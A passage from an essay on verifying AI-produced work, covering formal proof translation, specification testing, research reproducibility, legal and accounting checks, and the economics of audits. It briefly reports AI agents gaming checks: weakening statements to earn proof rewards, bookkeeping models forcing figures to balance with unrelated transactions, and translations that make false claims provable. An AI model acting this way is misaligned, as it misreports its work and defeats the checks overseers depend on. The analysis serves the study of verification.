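AI can make a false claim provable by repairing mistakes when it translates ordinary language into formal language. *FaithformBench* (Cornish et al., 2026) tested translation systems on deliberately wrong steps, such as "3^x = 5, so 3^(x+2) = 51", where the correct value is 9 × 5 = 45. One system translated this step but added the condition that x is a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3^x = 5, and the proof checker Lean accepts any conclusion from an impossible condition, including 3^(x+2) = 51.

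*LeanSide* (2026) found the same pattern in students' proofs. Experts judged that AI translation had misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps (2%) but 22 of 117 incorrect ones (19%), so such a translator is least reliable on the steps that most need checking.

Other errors come from word order. "Somebody here is at least as tall as everybody else" is an informative claim about a group, but "For everybody here, somebody is at least as tall" is true of any group, because each person is as tall as himself. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives a version of this mistake in Lean, in a theorem about the highest value of a function, and points out that a finished proof gives no sign of the error.

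A specification can also fail to match the program it is meant to describe. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) describe a case in which researchers asked Claude for a formal specification of etcd, a database that runs on several computers at once. Claude returned roughly the textbook description of the method etcd is based on, which passed every check but had little to do with etcd's actual code. Across leading AI models, such specifications scored near 100% for correct syntax but about 46% for agreement with the real program. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in saying that specifications need expert attention, but the figures come from other people's research.

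### Testing the specification

The usual reply is that specifications are much shorter than proofs, so people can examine them closely. This is plainly true of the Riemann hypothesis, but the advantage is smaller for software. According to the seL4 team's 2009 paper, seL4's most abstract specification is about 4,900 lines long, which is a tiny fraction of the length of the proof but more than half the length of the program. Wentworth's worry that stating what he wants could take as much work as writing the code is therefore plausible.

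People can test a specification without reading it. For example, a manager who can't read formal language can still say whether sorting 3, 1, 3 should give 1, 3. Software can then check whether the specification permits that answer. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026) tried this with AI-written specifications for 110 programs. Ordinary tests exposed nearly all the wrong or incomplete specifications. Those for four programs still had subtle faults, and Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all four once statements that the verifier should reject were added.

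Another way to test a specification is to break the program on purpose. If someone alters a sorting program so that it drops repeated numbers, and the verifier still accepts it, the specification must have a gap. *MutDafny* automates this test and has applied it to 118,458 pairs of original and altered programs. A person may still have to decide whether an altered program that passes is wrong or just different.

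AI can also look for faults directly. *Vero* (2026), a test of whether AI agents can build verified software, let agents challenge the specifications they received. For a challenge to succeed, the agent had to prove that the reference program violated the specification, that nothing could satisfy the specification, or that it contradicted another one. These challenges exposed 38 faults. Claude Opus 4.8 found 33 and OpenAI's Codex found 30, including 25 that both found.

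These numbers allow a rough estimate of how many faults both agents missed. Codex found 30 faults, including 25 (about 76%) of the 33 that Claude found. If it found the same share of all the faults, there were about 30 ÷ 0.76 = 39.5 in total, and the two agents together missed one or two. This assumes that faults one agent finds hard are no harder than usual for the other. AI systems tend to miss the same faults, so the true number is probably higher. The method also can't detect a specification whose only fault is that it is too weak. For example, "the output is in order" is true of a correct sorting program, satisfiable and consistent, so no agent could have won a challenge against it.

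Where no specification exists, a team can begin with the program itself. Python has no precise written definition, and in practice the standard is whatever CPython, the main program that runs it, does. In *Formalizing CPython* (2026), Andrews and Zhang had AI agents translate CPython's functions into Lean line by line. They tested each translation against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything, and a second agent then reviewed the work. By November 2026, 4,071 functions had passed, and the proofs had led to 418 bug reports. About 55 of these described ways for ordinary Python code to crash CPython or corrupt its memory. Writing specifications can be useful even when the code is sound. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (2026) reports that a large verification effort found no previously unknown memory-safety holes but did find incorrect safety comments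 and missing warnings.

It also helps to settle the specification before work on the proof starts. Tolmach and Klaus point out that an AI agent rewarded for finished proofs can get the reward more easily by weakening the statement it has to prove. At Google DeepMind, a person guided the agent that wrote the Signal specifications, and the system accepted other agents' proofs only if they matched the approved specifications. Alpöge's proof had to match a statement already in Mathlib.

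These methods shift some of the work from people who can read formal specifications to people who know what the program is for. An accountant can judge examples from an invoicing program better than a logician can. But examples cover only the cases somebody thought of. Of the AI-written specifications that passed Wang and colleagues' example tests, the software could prove that only 63.2% were equivalent to the reference specifications. A review of the 61 most suspicious references also found probable defects in 36 of them.

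Examples also work only where a person can recognise a wrong result. Nobody can tell from one encrypted message whether Signal has forward secrecy, because the property concerns everything an attacker might do with a stolen key. Cryptographers still have to decide what such an attacker can do and write it down correctly.

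## Science and professional work, where correctness cannot be proved

People with less specialist knowledge can check some parts of papers, reports and memos by comparing them with a source or running them on a computer. No proof assistant, however, can establish whether a new study is right or whether a client should sign a lease. The simpler checks are more useful when more of the work's quality depends on the parts they cover.

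### Turning a paper into a graph

Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation*, breaks the checking of a scientific paper into these tasks:

1. Find the central claims.
2. Find the evidence offered for each one.
3. Work out the assumptions, including any the author left unstated.
4. Decide whether the evidence supports the claims.
5. Judge whether the methods suit the question.
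6. Keep track of limitations, contradictions and open questions.

Ma argues that prose makes these tasks more work than necessary. An author knows which evidence supports which claim but writes it all up as a story, so every reader has to work out the connections again. Ma proposes that authors also publish a "blueprint", modelled on the way Lean users plan long proofs. The blueprint is a graph in which each claim, assumption and piece of evidence is a separate short entry, and arrows show which entries support which. A reviewer can examine one claim and its supporting entries without reading the rest, and can attach an objection that the author then has to answer.

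Software can flag a claim that has no support, or two claims that support only each other, but it can't decide whether a piece of evidence supports a claim. The blueprint therefore saves the checker much of the searching, but the checker must still do most of the judging, and specialist knowledge matters most there. Ma also doesn't address whether a result is new or important.

Ma has built a prototype and hypothesises that it saves checkers time, but has not tested this. Ma says earlier attempts to publish structured claims stalled because authors did the extra work and got little in return. Ma expects AI to take over much of that work, but acknowledges that a dishonest author could generate a plausible graph as easily as plausible prose.

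Even a blueprint written honestly saves time overall only if enough people use it. If it takes the author ten hours to write and saves each careful checker two, it takes five checkers to make up the author's time. A paper that only three referees examine closely would fall short of that number, while a clinical trial that hundreds of hospitals rely on would easily exceed it.

### Students who rerun economists' code

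Economics journals provide much better evidence about a narrower check. Since 2019 the American Economic Association (AEA) has had someone run a paper's code and compare the output with its tables before final acceptance. Undergraduates do almost all of this work. According to the AEA Data Editor, 201 students have taken part, and their laboratory at Cornell University has produced 4,470 reports on about 2,791 manuscripts.

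The students need some experience with statistical software and get about 20 hours of training. *Teaching for large-scale Reproducibility Verification* (Vilhuber, Son and colleagues, 2022) reports that students of engineering and sociology have done just as well as economics students. Each student follows a template to check whether the authors have described their data sources, whether all the code is there, and whether it produces the published numbers. A student typically has a paper for 10 to 14 days, partly because programs can take a long time to run. A more experienced student and then the Data Editor review each report. Awkward questions, such as how long is too long for a program to run, are discussed at a twice-weekly meeting.

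This is one of the clearest cases of less specialised people reliably carrying out a check on specialist work. Specialists still design the template, train the students and settle the hard cases, and authors have to prepare their files so that a stranger can use them.

Most reports ask for changes, usually small ones such as a fuller description of where the data came from. Failures used to be much more common. *Economics of Research Reproducibility* (Colliard, Hurlin and Pérignon, 2022) describes an attempt to reproduce 193 papers that one journal had published between 1996 and 2003 under a data-sharing policy. Only 69 had code and data available, and only 14 could be reproduced.

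By contrast, *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (Brodeur, 2026) reports that teams could reproduce over 85% of the published claims in 110 recent articles. All the articles came from leading journals that require authors to share code and data, and most of them also employ a data editor. The sample is not random, so the rate is probably lower for these fields as a whole.

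A result can be reproducible and still wrong. Code that counts every person twice will give the same wrong answer each time. So Brodeur's teams also looked for coding errors and tried other reasonable ways of analysing the same data.

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Does the code produce the published numbers? | Yes, for over 85% of claims |
| Does the code contain errors, beyond trivial ones? | Yes, in about 25% of articles |
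| Do statistically significant results survive a different analysis? | Yes, for 72% of estimates |

Trained students can answer the first question. The other two took researchers an average of 13 working days per article, and about 8% of teams spent more than 100. Teams with more coding experience tended to find fewer results that held up. Six groups of analysts each tested this pattern in their own way, and Brodeur reports that 86% of their estimates were consistent with it, although only half of those were statistically significant. If the pattern is real, having all the code and data does not make up for a lack of experience.

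The journals acknowledge that they certify little. According to the Econometric Society's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, its journals certify only that the code produces the published results. The Economic Journal's *Frequently Asked Questions* explain that the journal doesn't repeat studies because journals typically lack the time and resources.

The narrow check is fairly cheap. Colliard and colleagues put full verification at about $365 a paper, and a later version of their work, *The Economics of Computational Reproducibility* (Hurlin, Colliard and Pérignon, 2024), estimates that journals could halve the cost by coordinating. The check may soon need hardly any people. *Scaling Reproducibility* (Xu and Yang, 2026) describes an AI-assisted workflow that fetches a paper's files, runs the code and matches the output to the published tables. Xu and Yang applied it to a sample of 384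 political science studies.

### Judging a study before the results exist

Rerunning the code can't show how many other analyses the authors tried before they found one that worked. Registered reports are meant to solve this problem. The journal reviews the question, the methods and the planned analysis before the authors collect any data. If it approves them, it commits to publishing the study whatever the results, provided the authors follow the plan.

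Someone with little training can compare the plan with the finished paper and notice that the researchers promised 200 participants but reported on 150, or that they switched to a different measure of success. Without the plan, even the best specialist could only guess at such changes. But specialists still have to judge whether the plan is good. They do this earlier than usual, while the researchers can still fix a bad design, but they can't yet tell whether the researchers will carry out the study competently, record the data honestly or interpret the results sensibly.

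*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports. This suggests that the format prevents a good deal of selective reporting, though some of the gap may arise because researchers prefer registered reports for hypotheses they already doubt.

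Researchers sometimes have a good reason to depart from their plan. Nearly all of Brodeur's teams that wrote a plan for their reanalysis departed from it, because they couldn't tell from the original article which tests the data would allow. A non-specialist who compares the plan with the paper can spot such a change but usually can't say whether it was justified.

Someone also has to compare the published analyses with the registered plan. In 2024 *Nature Human Behaviour* retracted a paper about rigorous research methods, which was not a registered report. The paper stated that its analyses were registered in advance, but critics checked the registered plans and found that the analyses behind the main claim were missing from them.

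### Three office products, before and after

Businesses rarely have rules like a journal's, but they can change the software that produces the work. Hamel Husain, a consultant who helps companies test AI products, argues that when developers find a product's output hard to test, customers often find it hard to check too. *“It’s Hard to Eval” Is a Product Smell* (Husain, 2026) describes three products he advised on and sketches how each could be redesigned.

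One example is an AI data analyst. When an employee asks for a product's net revenue last quarter, the original version answers only "$4.21 million". The redesigned version also shows how it defined net revenue, which colleague's analysis it started from, the database queries it ran and what it could not confirm. In this sketch, the $0.7 million deducted for returns is an estimate because that quarter's returns are not in the database yet. A manager who can't read database code can see that this deduction, equal to about a sixth of the answer, is uncertain.

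Another product writes lesson plans for physical education teachers. It originally wrote each plan from scratch, so the teacher had to judge all of it. The new version adapts a plan that 14 schools already use and marks two changes, with a reason for each, so the teacher can concentrate on those. One change shortens the warm-up to fit a 45-minute class. The sketch also seems to contain a mistake, because the plan calls for three station markers but the teacher's equipment list has only cones and balls. Neither marked change mentions the markers, so a teacher who reviewed only the changes would not discover the problem until the lesson.

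The third product reads an injured worker's medical records and drafts an expert report for a doctor to sign. The original version turned 18 records into 52 pages of prose, and checking them against the records could take as long as writing the report. In the redesign, the doctor reviews individual findings, each linked to a page in the records. One finding is that two examiners disagree about the result of a leg test, and another is that the worker strained his back in 2019. The software assembles a report only after the doctor has accepted or dismissed each finding. The original draft's section on causes omitted the strain and stated that the worker had no documented history of back treatment before the accident.

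With the redesigns, the manager can notice some problems that previously took a data analyst to find, but the medical report still needs a doctor to check it. All three redesigns also depend on specialist knowledge at the design stage, because Husain finds out how experts check such work and builds those steps into the product. He gives no figures for errors or time saved, so the designs are plausible but unproven.

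### Linked citations and bank balances

Lawyers and accountants have long cited outside evidence for their claims. In the 2023 New York case *Mata v. Avianca*, two lawyers filed a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented, and the judge imposed a $5,000 fine. Anyone with access to a legal database could have found that the decisions did not exist.

Telling whether a real decision supports the point takes more skill. In 2024, Magesh, Surani and colleagues put over 200 questions to legal research tools that link their answers to sources (*Hallucination-Free?*, 2025). Depending on the tool, between 17% and 33% of answers contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support the answer. Those rates are out of date, but the difficulty remains, because a passage may contain exactly the right words when the court was only summarising an argument it went on to reject.

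The equivalent in accounting is a bank reconciliation, in which a clerk compares the company's records with the bank's and explains every difference. Suppose the books show €50,000 and the bank statement shows €47,000. A €3,000 deposit that the bank has not yet processed would explain the difference. A clerk can do this without being an accountant, and it catches missing and duplicated entries. It doesn't catch a €2,000 repair recorded as new equipment, because that error makes the company's profit wrong without changing the bank balance.

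The evidence also has to come from an independent source. In 2020 the German payments company Wirecard collapsed after admitting that €1.9 billion supposedly held in bank accounts probably did not exist. The *Financial Times* reported that its auditor, EY, had for years relied on documents from Wirecard and a trustee without asking one of the banks directly. Asking a bank for a balance takes little expertise, but someone at EY had to insist on getting the figure from the bank itself.

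AI can also make a reconciliation unreliable as a check by forcing the figures to balance. In 2025 the accounting software company Penrose had AI models keep a real business's books over a simulated year. The best models started well, but their errors built up, and some used unrelated transactions to make the figures balance.

### A memo with ten claims

An invented example shows how much a non-specialist can check when claims are linked to sources. A shop wants to leave its lease early, and an AI system writes a memo containing ten claims, each linked to a passage in the lease, a statute or a court decision. An office manager with no legal training spends five minutes on each claim. She sends the memo back because it gives the notice period as three months, while the linked clause requires six. In the corrected version, all ten claims match their passages.

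The advice could still be wrong. Parliament may have changed the law last year, and a checker could not discover this from the ten passages. Or every claim may be correct but the overall judgement may be poor, because the landlord would probably have accepted a cheaper deal.

Suppose the firm receives 100 such memos, and 43 of them have one fault each. The manager catches nine out of ten unsupported claims, which the AI system then corrects, but she can't detect the other kinds of fault.

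| Fault | Memos before her check | Memos after it |
|---|---|---|
| A passage does not support the claim | 30 | 3 |
| An important authority is missing | 8 | 8 |
| The overall judgement is unsound | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 43 | 16 |

Her check removes nearly two-thirds of the faults, which is well worth 50 minutes a memo if bad advice is expensive. But 997 of the 1,000 claims now match their sources, so a firm that measured quality this way would score 99.7% while 16% of its memos were wrong. Her results also don't show which memos have the remaining faults. To find them, a lawyer would have to consider all 100 memos, but could skip most of the work of comparing passages.

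### Looking for what is missing

Some omissions are easy to detect once a specialist has listed what a document should contain. Cunningham suggests having AI check that an insurance claim answers all the relevant questions, or that a tax return satisfies each of the tax authority's rules. This works less well for the lease memo, because nobody can list in advance every legal authority that might matter to an unusual lease.

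Another method is to sample the documents that a search did not return. David Blair and M. E. Maron did this in a classic 1985 study of a lawsuit with about 40,000 documents. The lawyers searched until they believed they had at least 75% of the relevant ones. Blair and Maron then had them judge samples of the documents that the searches had not returned, and estimated that the searches had found only about 20% of the relevant documents. The lawyers were specialists who knew the case well, but they had not realised how much they were missing.

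Suppose a search finds 500 relevant documents and leaves 20,000 documents unselected. A lawyer reads a random 400 of the unselected documents and finds that 8 are relevant, or 2%. That implies about 400 relevant documents among the 20,000, so the search found roughly 500 of the 900 relevant documents, or 56%. A clerk can draw the sample and do the calculation, and the lawyer has to read 400 documents instead of 20,000.

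But sampling is a poor way to find a single decisive document, and it can only cover a collection that somebody thought to search. In court, the other side has a strong reason to look for whatever a lawyer left out, much as the opponents did in the debate experiments. No one has the same reason to look for omissions in an internal memo unless the firm appoints someone to argue against it.

### Does the checker have to rebuild the reasoning?

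Feng and Liu (2026), in *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching*, doubt that researchers save much effort by directing AI agents and reviewing the output. They argue that reviewing someone else's 200-line program takes more concentration than writing it, because the reviewer has to reconstruct the author's logic before judging it. Likewise, deciding whether a statistical analysis suits the data takes the same knowledge as choosing the analysis. Researchers who delegate to AI therefore spend their effort inspecting work instead of producing it, and they will be tempted to skim when tired.

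Feng and Liu argue this but do not measure the effort involved. Their argument is consistent with weak evidence in Brodeur's data that experienced teams find more problems. But the AEA's students can confirm that the code produces the published numbers without understanding the economics, and the office manager didn't need to reconstruct any legal reasoning. The objection seems right about judging whether work is sound overall, but too strong when applied to other checks.

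Ma agrees that checkers now have to rebuild an author's reasoning, but blames the way authors write it up. The disagreement is about whether following a recorded argument is much easier than reconstructing an unrecorded one. Researchers could test this by planting the same errors in ordinary papers and in blueprints, then comparing how many errors specialists and non-specialists find and how long they take. Feng and Liu would presumably welcome the experiment, since they also want designers to treat the effort of checking as a central constraint.

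Cunningham's answer is to let AI do the rebuilding, since he thinks it may improve refereeing more than writing. He predicts that documents will come with a checklist on which several AI systems have recorded whether the facts are accurate, the logic is consistent and the central idea is new. He also argues that cheap ideas and cheap checks make each other more valuable. Suppose each idea has a 10% chance of being worth €1,000, and a firm checks its ideas one at a time until it finds a good one. With n ideas and a cost of c per check, its expected gain is

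(1 − 0.9ⁿ) × (1,000 − 10c)

If checking an idea costs €90, having twenty ideas instead of one raises the expected gain from €10 to about €88. If checking costs €10, the same change raises it from €90 to about €791. An AI system that produces many ideas is therefore worth much more to a firm that can check them cheaply.

Cunningham expects credentials to matter less as a result. But he quotes the social scientist Ryan Briggs, who expects researchers' reputations to matter more because nobody can read everything. Cunningham's model supports Briggs's view if AI mainly adds polish to weak papers.

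Novelty, one item on Cunningham's checklist, is a check for omission, because the same idea may have appeared in a paper the author never read. AI might help most here, since it can search far more papers than a human referee. Ma cites tests from 2025 in which AI systems did badly at finding significant errors in scientific manuscripts. Today's models are much stronger, but they also write more convincing papers, and it isn't clear whether they have improved faster at finding errors or at writing convincingly.

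## Why buyers have paid little for verification

Economists seldom left code that a stranger could run until journals required it for publication. Software firms have mostly shipped code without proving it correct, although the methods for doing so are decades old. Few people have paid for checking, which is odd if it is so useful.

There are at least five explanations, and several may hold in the same market. They matter now because they imply different outcomes as AI makes checking cheap.

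| Why buyers paid little | What should happen when checking becomes cheap |
|---|---|
| Checking cost more than the errors it prevented | Firms check much more, starting where errors are most expensive |
| The losses fell on others | Firms check more only once a check costs less than their own share of the loss |
| Buyers could not tell good checking from bad | Poor checks drive out good ones, unless buyers can confirm the result themselves |
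| Producers preferred not to be checked | Producers avoid even free checks, or look for a lenient checker |
| Too few people had the skills | Checking grows quickly until another skill, such as writing specifications, runs short |

A check may go unbought because it costs too much or because the losses it would prevent fall mostly on someone other than the buyer, and the lack of a sale doesn't show which. Suppose the faults in a program will do €1 million of damage, of which its maker will bear €50,000, and a proof would prevent all the damage. At €2 million, the proof would cost more than it saves. If the price fell by nine-tenths to €200,000, the proof would save €800,000 overall, but the maker still wouldn't buy it, because that would mean spending €200,000 to save €50,000.

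### What a proof had to compete with

Kleppmann argues that for most systems, the expected cost of bugs was lower than that of the proofs that would eliminate them. He adds that users bear much of the cost of bugs, and that perhaps a few hundred people in the world knew how to write such proofs, a number he calls a wild guess.

At an assumed €150,000 per person-year, seL4's proof would have cost €3 million, or about €345 for each line of code. Few programs have bugs that expensive, so the argument is plausible. But Kleppmann doesn't estimate what bugs cost. He infers that they cost less than proofs because firms didn't buy proofs, but firms that ignored their users' losses wouldn't have bought them either.

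Surveys of industrial use are more favourable to the methods. In 2009 Jim Woodcock and colleagues collected reports on 62 industrial projects that had used formal methods, a family of mathematical techniques that includes full proof. Respondents reported better quality in 92% of the projects, lower costs in about 37% and higher costs in 7%. People who had a good experience were probably more willing to report it, and many of the projects used lighter techniques than full proof. In 2020 Hubert Garavel and colleagues asked 130 experts what was holding the methods back. About seven in ten said that engineers lacked the training, which was the most common answer.

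According to *Is AI the Catalyst for Practical Software Verification?* (2025), few technology companies used verification in development other than the database company MongoDB and Amazon's cloud business, AWS. The essay attributes this to tools that were too narrow or required too much specialist effort for the return. AWS has a direct financial reason to verify its software, because it runs that software itself and loses money when it fails.

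If cost and a shortage of skills were the only obstacles, cheap AI-written proofs should soon largely remove them. Kleppmann expects this, and thinks the remaining delay will come from engineers who haven't yet realised that the methods are practical.

### Security as a market for lemons

Cheaper proofs would make less difference if the problem is incentives. In *Why Information Security is Hard*, Anderson (2001) argued that bad incentives were at least as much to blame for insecure computer systems as bad technology. His first example is fraud at cash machines. When a customer of an American bank disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks there became careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks spent less on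 security but had much less fraud.

A comparison of a few countries can't rule out other causes, but it does separate the cost of checking from the incentive to check. The American banks spent no more than the others, but they spent it on things that worked, presumably because they paid for the failures.

Anderson also argued that a maker willing to build a secure product may find no buyers for it. He borrowed an example from the economist George Akerlof, in which a town has 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones ("lemons") worth $1,000 each. Sellers know which is which but buyers don't, so buyers offer the average of $2,000. The owners of good cars won't sell at that price, and once buyers notice that only lemons are left, the price falls to $1,000. A verified program is like one of the good cars if buyers can't tell it from an unverified one.

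*Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (Financial Cryptography, 2010) replies that the comparison with used cars fails because sellers of security are as ignorant as their customers. It cites a survey in which nearly every company rated its security controls as equally effective, although the number and cost of incidents varied widely. This is good evidence that the companies buying security are ignorant, but not much evidence about the sellers. The disagreement matters for remedies, because a seller who knows that the product is good can offer a guarantee at little risk, whereas one who doesn't know would learn something from a proof, as the buyer would.

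The usual remedy for a lemons market is a certificate from somebody independent. The US government evaluated products it would rely on under an early scheme, the Orange Book, but under its international successor, the Common Criteria, the vendor chooses and pays a licensed laboratory. Anderson argued that this encouraged vendors to look for the laboratory that asked the fewest questions, charged the least or finished soonest. He had been involved in about six disputed cases and found the certification unsatisfactory in all of them, though cases that reach a dispute are likely to be among the worst.

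Anderson also noticed that a certificate can leave the user worse off. If someone forges a customer's digital signature, the customer may want a court to order the release of the signing product's full documentation. A judge may be less willing to order this if the product has an official certificate.

Cheaper checking would reduce the cost of certificates like these without making them more informative. A machine-checked proof has an advantage here because a sceptical buyer can rerun the proof checker, but the buyer still has to find out what the theorem covers.

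### The division flaw that cost $475 million

Intel, the producer, bore the losses in 1994 when users found that its new Pentium processor got some divisions slightly wrong because a lookup table in the chip lacked five entries. Dividing 4,195,835 by 3,145,727, for example, gave about 1.33374 instead of 1.33382. A tester who believed that no division could reach those entries would not have tried to reach them.

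Intel first kept the flaw quiet and then restricted who could get a replacement. After weeks of bad publicity, it offered one to anybody who asked. Intel's 1994 annual report records a $475 million pre-tax charge for replacing and writing off the processors.

Owners could confirm the fault in Intel's processors by typing one division into a spreadsheet, without knowing anything about chip design. They also knew whom to blame because Intel had been advertising its processors directly to the public, whereas it is harder to tell who is responsible for most bad software.

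Chip makers then invested in proofs. Intel's competitor AMD was developing its K5 processor, and by March 1996 Moore, Lynch and Kaufmann had written up a proof that the chip's 32-step division program always rounds correctly, published as *A Mechanically Checked Proof of the AMD5K86 Floating-Point Division Program* (1998). The timing suggests that the Pentium flaw was one reason for this work. Formal verification of arithmetic has been a focus at Intel since the flaw, according to *Hardware Security Leak Detection by Symbolic Simulation* (2021), by two of its engineers, Bar Kama and Kaivola. It became routine with the Pentium 4 in 1999, and since 2005 it has covered all the circuits that carry data through calculations in Intel's Core processors.

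For years these proofs supplemented ordinary testing. *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine* (Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues, 2009) describes a project in which Intel used proof as the main check on the part of the chip that carries out calculations, and dropped the large programme of semi-random tests it would normally have run. Testing could never have covered every case, because a single operation on two 80-bit numbers has 2¹⁶⁰ possible inputs, or more than 10⁴⁸.

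The work took about 20 person-years, but a conventional testing team would have been nearly as large, so proof added little to the cost. Three bugs escaped into manufactured chips, fewer than in any other major part of the processor:

- The specification for one operation was incomplete.
- The engineers had not yet verified one piece of logic when the design went to the factory.
- The circuit correctly followed a protocol that was itself wrong.

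This history counts against the idea that scarce skills were enough to prevent verification, because Intel also needed rare specialists and managed to hire and keep them. It fits the idea that firms pay for checking when they bear the losses, but chips also differ from software in other ways. A software firm can send out a correction overnight, while a chip maker may have to replace the product. Arithmetic also has a published international standard for correct answers, which most software lacks.

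### Companies that bought audits without being told to

The argument so far assumes that demand for checking was low, which is not true of company accounts. *Agency Problems, Auditing, and the Theory of the Firm* (Watts and Zimmerman, 1983) traces audits back to the English merchant guilds of the Middle Ages, long before any law required companies to have them. Britain required many companies to have auditors in 1844, dropped the requirement in 1856 and restored it for companies in general only in 1900. Many companies kept their auditors in the meantime.

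Early auditors were often ordinary guild members or company shareholders. Professional accountants largely replaced them during the nineteenth century as the work became more complicated.

The usual explanation is that managers pay for audits because investors charge a company more for capital when they doubt its accounts. If a bank will lend a company €1 million at 8% on unaudited accounts but at 7% on audited ones, the audit saves the company €10,000 a year. Any audit that costs less than that is worth buying, even if the managers dislike being checked.

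By George Benston's count, about 82% of companies on the New York Stock Exchange had audits in 1926, eight years before US law required public companies to have them. Chee Chow (1982) found that among American companies in 1926, the larger ones and those with more debt were more likely to hire an outside auditor. This fits the theory, since lenders and distant shareholders have the most to fear from managers. But large companies could also afford audits more easily, and a later study in New Zealand didn't find the expected pattern.

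The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, added to this demand by law. It required many public companies to have an outside auditor test their internal controls as well as their accounts. Peter Iliev (2010) compared small companies on either side of the size limit for the new rules. Those that had to comply paid nearly twice as much for their audits and, on balance, lost market value, which suggests that their investors did not think the extra checking was worth its price.

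Sarbanes-Oxley also affected private companies and nonprofits, which hire from the same pool of accounting firms as public companies. Those firms moved staff to the most profitable work. Chicago Booth's *How Sarbanes-Oxley Led to Pricier Audits for Everyone* reports that private companies, which can choose whether to have an audit, bought less from auditors, while nonprofits, many of which can't choose, paid higher fees. When specialists are scarce, compulsory checking can therefore displace some voluntary checking.

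### Who pays the auditor

A factory's neighbours have much more reason than its bank to worry about its smoke, but they can't penalise it by charging more interest, as the bank can. In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, in India, ordered the most polluting factories to have an independent audit every year. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured the pollution and reported to the state regulator.

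The auditors were specialists, whose teams had to include people with degrees in environmental engineering, chemical engineering, chemistry and biology. They could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike them off for false reports. Yet regulators, auditors and factories all told researchers that the system produced unreliable information. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, much less than it cost to take all the measurements, so some auditors were probably not taking them.

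In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat to a new system, which ran for two years.

| | Existing system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
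| Who paid | The plant | A central fund |
| Fee | About 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees, fixed in advance |
| Re-checks | None that auditors expected | Unannounced, for 20% of readings |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, a fee of 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

Staff from engineering colleges did the re-checks, usually within a couple of weeks, measuring the same pollutants at the same points. Near the end, they also re-checked a sample of plants under the existing system without warning the auditors.

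Under the existing system, the auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but re-checks found that 59% did. The auditors reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, while the re-checks found only 19% in that range. Across all the pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant to be within the limit.

The new system reduced these false readings by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Some firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants where somebody else had assigned and paid them. The improvement therefore didn't come from hiring more honest or skilful auditors.

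About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new system. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* gives this as a fall of 28%. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and it seems to have come from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. The effect on air pollution and the increase in the share of readings within the limits were both small enough to be chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system also raise the 0.21 estimate, which falls to 0.11 when the top 1% of readings are capped.

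The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show what central payment would do alone. Duflo and colleagues think the parts depend on one another. A plant could still bribe a centrally paid auditor if nobody re-checked the readings, and re-checks would do less if auditors still needed a reputation for leniency to find work. But reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus had an effect of its own.

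The Gujarat experiment is the best evidence that producers sometimes prefer not to be checked. The plants were buying a certificate, and a cheaper way to measure smoke would probably have lowered its price without making it more accurate. The remedy needed very few extra specialists, because re-checking a fifth of the readings was enough to change the rest. But the remedy worked only because the regulator acted on bad reports. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants.

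The state adopted random assignment in 2015, using software so that neither auditors nor officials could choose who audited a plant. Plants pay a fixed fee. A national scheme followed in 2025, when about half of the 11,562 posts at India's state pollution boards were vacant. The rules from India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) require random assignment and forbid auditors to have a financial interest in the projects they audit. But they allow a project's owner to commission audits, and they leave the fees to later guidelines. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) points out that the rules don't address the conflict of interest that payment can create.

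American companies still choose and pay their auditors, even after the accounting reforms of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Duflo and colleagues note that three former chairmen of the US Securities and Exchange Commission supported making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress left that out of the Act. Investors can punish a company whose accounts they distrust, which may be why company audits seem to work better than Gujarat's did.

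### Signs of change in 2026

Proofs have become much cheaper, so demand should already be rising if cost was the main obstacle. The largest projects of 2026 are weak evidence of rising demand. Users of the 123 open-source libraries that Anthropic and Theorem verified did not pay for the proofs, and Anthropic sells the AI that wrote the proofs. Start-ups are also offering automated verification. Customers paying more for verified products, or insurers charging less to cover them, would be better evidence of voluntary demand.

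Demand for outside checks on AI companies comes more from government than from customers. In December 2026 Reuters reported a White House announcement that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The promise is part of the voluntary commitments the companies signed with President Trump in September. Companies that depend on the government's goodwill may still find such a request hard to refuse, so their agreement doesn't show that their customers wanted audits or would pay for them.

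Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may have to start without an agreed standard to check against. The companies will also hire the auditors themselves, as the factories in Gujarat did before the experiment. AI companies have more public reputation to lose than a textile mill does, and their auditors may be honest. Assigning auditors at random, paying them a fixed fee from a common fund and re-checking their work unannounced would reduce the need to rely on reputation and honesty.

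## Companies that sell automated verification

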